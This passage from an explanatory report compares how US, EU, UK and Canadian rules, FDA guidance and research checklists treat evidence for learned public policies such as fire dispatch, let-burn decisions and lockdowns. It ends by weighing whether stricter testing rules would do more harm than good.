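| Which crews go to which fires | Possible if data arrive quickly | Start with low-risk fires | Randomise regions, though there are few and they share crews |
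| Whether to let a fire burn | Reveals only disagreements | Start with remote forests in mild weather | Could measure costs this year, but not the effect on fuel over decades |
| When to impose a national lockdown | Possible during a live outbreak | Difficult, because infections cross regional borders | Usually impossible, because one order covers everyone |

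## What laws, official guidance and research checklists require

A US federal agency that wants to rely on a learned policy must follow rules from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's memo *M-25-21* (2025) covers AI of every kind and names reinforcement learning in its definition. It excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, but adds that no system is too simple to count as AI. A fire policy would therefore probably count as AI if an optimiser set its cut-offs, but not if a fire manager chose them.

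### The US rules for high-impact AI

The main safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services, decisions about federal benefits, and risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing, but having a person approve each decision is not enough to rebut it. Assigning fire crews would probably fall under emergency services. Epidemic restrictions aren't on the list, but they would meet the general definition because they affect human health.

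Before using a high-impact system, OMB requires an agency to:

- test it in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes", and plan how to reduce the risks
- assess its impact, including its expected benefit compared with existing processes, the quality of its data, its effects on civil rights and its costs
- have the assessment reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system
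- get a signature from the official who accepts the risk.

After that, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, let people appeal.

The comparison with existing processes is the closest the memo comes to requiring an estimate of a policy's value, but the agency can support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a written argument may be enough. The testing rule is equally loose. A forest agency could run a let-burn policy through 50 simulated centuries, report the average cost, and call this pre-deployment testing without checking whether the simulated fires spread like real ones.

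The public learns little about agencies' tests of their AI systems. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency answers one multiple-choice question about whether it has tested a deployed high-impact system and another about independent review. The agency describes the expected benefits and the data in its own words, but the form has no field for test results.

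Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt out where possible. Agencies can use these pilots to collect evidence they lack, although they are not required to include a comparison group. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

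### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on an inquiry to 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required answers for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact use. Several large departments, including Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, had not posted updated inventories.

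The Department of Energy reclassified as not high-impact two deployed uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Those decisions may well be right, but they show how much the classification depends on an agency's own judgement. In August, the federal personnel agency advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

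Oversight bodies and outside critics found more basic gaps. The Small Business Administration did not publish its first AI inventory until March 2026, and GAO reports that officials there could not explain why it had not done so earlier, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. The agency's inspector general later called for better classification of high-impact uses (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have failed to meet even minimal transparency standards.

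Human oversight may also be hard to maintain. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture, which includes the Forest Service, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

### The European Union's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also sets stricter duties for listed uses. Annex III includes systems that dispatch firefighters, police or ambulances or set priorities among calls, systems that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits, and systems that assess the security, migration or health risks posed by people entering a country. Greece's Eva would probably fall into the last group if it started today. A refugee placement tool is harder to classify, because the asylum category concerns who qualifies for protection, not where they live. Annex III does not mention policies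 that set lockdown levels for a whole country, and it has no general category like the American one that would cover them.

Developers of high-risk systems must test them against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. But representative data may still lack overlap. For example, a region that suppresses every fire has no records of what happens when a fire is left to burn.

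The Act goes further than M-25-21 on the choice of objective. Its Annex IV requires technical documentation to state what the system is "designed to optimise for". If the Act covered a lockdown policy, the developer would have to tell regulators that the policy traded deaths against weeks of restrictions. The Act doesn't require anyone to show that the weighting is reasonable, or that an elected official chose it. Public bodies must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, but that assessment covers who might be harmed, not whether the policy works better than the old one.

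Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as dispatch, benefits and migration | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
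| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use when the duties began | August 2, 2030 |

A fire service that adopts a dispatch policy in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied, as long as the design didn't change significantly.

### Conditions for testing on real people

*Article 60* of the EU AI Act allows developers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before release. They must first submit a plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit answer, according to The Art of Service's compliance guide *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*. Under *Article 61*, participants must give informed consent before taking part. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted.

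Article 60 also limits a test to six months, extendable once by another six, and requires that the system's decisions can be effectively reversed and disregarded. A trial of phone calls could meet these conditions easily. A dispatcher can disregard a recommendation about a fire, but nobody can reverse the damage that results from following it. It is also unclear whose consent a fire service would need when a decision affects a whole town.

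Letting participants withdraw their consent protects them, but it can distort a trial's results. Suppose a benefits office randomly assigns 600 volunteers to an old or a new policy, with 300 in each group. Good outcomes go to 210 people under the old policy (70 percent) and 200 under the new one (67 percent). If 30 people with bad outcomes under the new policy withdraw and have their records deleted before the analysis, its success rate becomes 200 out of 270 (74 percent), which makes the worse policy look better. An office can reduce this problem by publishing how many people left each group.

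### British and Canadian guidance

The UK Treasury issued the Aqua Book in 2015, after modelling mistakes had forced the government to cancel the award of a major rail franchise. It covers all analytical models that inform government decisions, including simulators. It distinguishes *verification*, which checks that a model does what its designers intended, from *validation*, which checks that the model suits the question. For example, the FLARE fire simulator gives ground crews unlimited water. If its designers intended this, the simulator would pass verification, but an agency planning real deployments should fail it on validation.

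The Aqua Book says that checks should be proportionate to the risk and that analysts should explain the uncertainty to decision makers. These principles are sound for a simulator, but they don't cover how to correct for the winner's curse when an optimiser has used the simulator to choose a policy.

The Treasury's separate guidance on evaluating AI interventions, a supplement to its Magenta Book on evaluation, deals with confounding more directly. It treats an AI tool like any other government programme, so evaluators should measure its effect against a credible comparison group, preferably a randomised one. This helps agencies that can run a trial but is much less useful to those that have only old records and a simulator.

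Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making assigns systems to four levels based on how serious, lasting and reversible their effects are. Higher levels have stricter rules, such as those on peer review and explanations, and a person must make the final decision at the top two levels. Departments must test their data for unintended bias and publish information on whether the system is effective. The directive applies to administrative decisions about the people and organisations a department serves, so it would cover decisions about benefits but probably not decisions to let a fire burn.

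Requiring a human decision is no substitute for testing the policy, since officials may approve nearly everything, as the Swiss placement officers did.

### How the US drug regulator judges models

Makers of medical devices often use simulations to show that a product is safe, for instance by calculating the stress on an implant. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on how credible such a simulation has to be. Under this guidance, the manufacturer first states the exact question the model will help answer, then assesses how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Together these two factors determine the *model risk*, and a higher risk calls for stronger evidence.

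The same reasoning distinguishes between public policies. If a charity uses a simulator to choose between two call schedules and then tests both on real mothers, the simulator has little influence and a mistake wastes some calls. The simulator has nearly all the influence when a forest agency adopts a 100-year policy based on simulations alone, and a mistake could destroy a town. Under M-25-21, both uses could face the same testing requirement if they counted as high-impact.

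The FDA also distinguishes *calibration*, in which developers adjust a model to fit data, from validation against independent data. By this standard, the English epidemic model's close match with the intensive-care record counts only as calibration.

The 2023 guidance covers models based on physical or biological mechanisms, but not stand-alone machine learning. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI that supports decisions about drugs uses the same two factors. Neither document sets a universal pass mark. The developer proposes how accurate the model needs to be, and FDA reviewers can challenge the proposal. A learned fire policy would have no equivalent outside reviewer, because the independent reviewer under M-25-21 works for the agency that wants to use the system.

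### Guidelines from researchers

The most relevant questions come from medicine. Gottesman and colleagues had shown in 2018 how easily records can flatter a sepsis policy. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), they turned those lessons into three questions for anyone judging such a policy:

1. Did the algorithm have access to all the information that influenced doctors' decisions?
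2. How many patients actually received treatment like the treatment it recommends?
3. Will it behave as intended when doctors use it?

The first question is about confounding, the second is about overlap, and the third is partly about the reward function. For example, an algorithm rewarded only for reaching a target blood pressure may give harmful doses of the drugs that raise it. A fire agency could use all three questions almost unchanged. But they have no thresholds, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether 25 matching patients are enough. Rhee's later checklist for stroke policies includes some numerical thresholds.

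More recent guidelines focus on what researchers should report. The TARGET statement of 2025 has 21 items for studies that use existing records to imitate a randomised trial. Researchers describe the trial they would have liked to run, including who could have taken part and which treatments they would have compared. This would expose some problems with fire records. For example, an analyst deciding which fires could have entered a let-burn trial might notice that managers had never let a fire burn within five miles of a town.

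For simulators, the EPIFORGE guidelines of 2020 list 19 items that epidemic forecasting studies should report, including their data, assumptions and validation. The guidelines don't cover choosing between policies. A study can follow a reporting guideline perfectly and still present weak evidence, and no fire or health agency has to follow these guidelines.

The table shows how far each instrument covers the four problems that most often undermine evidence about learned policies.

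| Instrument | Overlap | Confounding | Simulator validity | Choice of objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | No | No | Only through a general duty to test | Purpose and expected benefit, but not the formula |
| EU AI Act | No, though data must be representative | No | Only through general testing rules | Developers must document it |
| Aqua Book | Not specifically | Not specifically | Yes | The analysis must fit the question |
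| Treasury guidance on AI interventions | Indirectly, through comparison groups | Yes | No | Evaluators choose outcomes in advance |
| Canada's directive | No | No, its bias tests concern fairness | No | Departments report on effectiveness |
| FDA guidance of 2023 | No | No | Yes, in the most detail | Developers define the question, but not a reward |
| Healthcare RL guidelines of 2019 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
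| TARGET | Partly | Yes | No | Authors define the outcome |
| EPIFORGE | No | No | Authors report how they validated the forecast | No |

Only one of the instruments, a short article for medical researchers, covers overlap, confounding and whether the objective is appropriate. None of the laws or binding directives requires an agency to examine overlap or confounding, so an agency could comply with all of them and still rely on an estimate as fragile as the AI Clinician's.

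### Would stricter rules do more harm than good?

Many officials think the existing requirements are a burden. When OMB issued its 2025 memos, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI, according to the White House (2025). The EU postponed its rules partly because starting on time would have raised the cost of compliance. An agency that has lost staff may have nobody who can calculate an effective sample size or judge whether it is adequate.

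A more fundamental objection is that current practice has rarely passed such tests. The Interior Secretary's full-suppression instruction of April 2026 came from a person, so M-25-21 did not require anyone to test it. A learned policy that let a few remote fires burn would need a test, an impact assessment and a review. If full suppression is the worse policy, requiring proof only for its replacement will keep full suppression in place. Agencies also cannot collect the records that could provide this proof while they suppress every fire.

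Supporters of strict rules can reply that a learned policy needs more scrutiny than a manager's rule of thumb, even a bad one, because of the winner's curse. When a policy is picked from thousands of candidates for its score in a simulator, that score is likely to overstate how well it will perform. A learned policy can also repeat the same error in every district on the same day. Public trust matters too, and the Federation of American Scientists argues that guidance on risk assessments, inventories and ways to seek redress plays an outsized role in building it.

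There is little evidence that the current rules have blocked useful systems. FedScoop found that agencies had rarely used their power to waive requirements by April 2026, and they would probably have issued more waivers if the rules had been stopping critical work. The low number of waivers is not conclusive, though, because agencies could also avoid the rules by relabelling a system, missing the deadline or never proposing the system.

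Whether an agency should delay a policy to gather better evidence depends on how long the evidence would take to arrive. Suppose a new dispatch policy has a 70 percent chance of saving 10 lives a year and a 30 percent chance of causing 20 extra deaths a year. Adopting it at once saves one life a year on average, or 10 over a decade. If the agency instead spends a year finding out whether the policy works, and adopts it only if it does, it saves an average of 0.7 × 10 × 9 = 63 lives over the same decade. If finding out takes nine years, waiting saves an average of only 7 lives, so the agency would do better to adopt the policy immediately.

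The agency might also learn while using the policy. If it could detect the harm within a year and stop, adopting the policy at once would save about 64 lives on average, slightly more than waiting for the test. But in the bad case, 20 people would die in the first year, and an agency might reasonably refuse to take that risk without the consent of the people affected.

If a forest policy's worst effects appear after 40 years, neither a trial nor monitoring can reveal them in time. A rule requiring direct proof would in effect ban any change of policy, and the forest would remain under the existing policy, which is also untested over 40 years.
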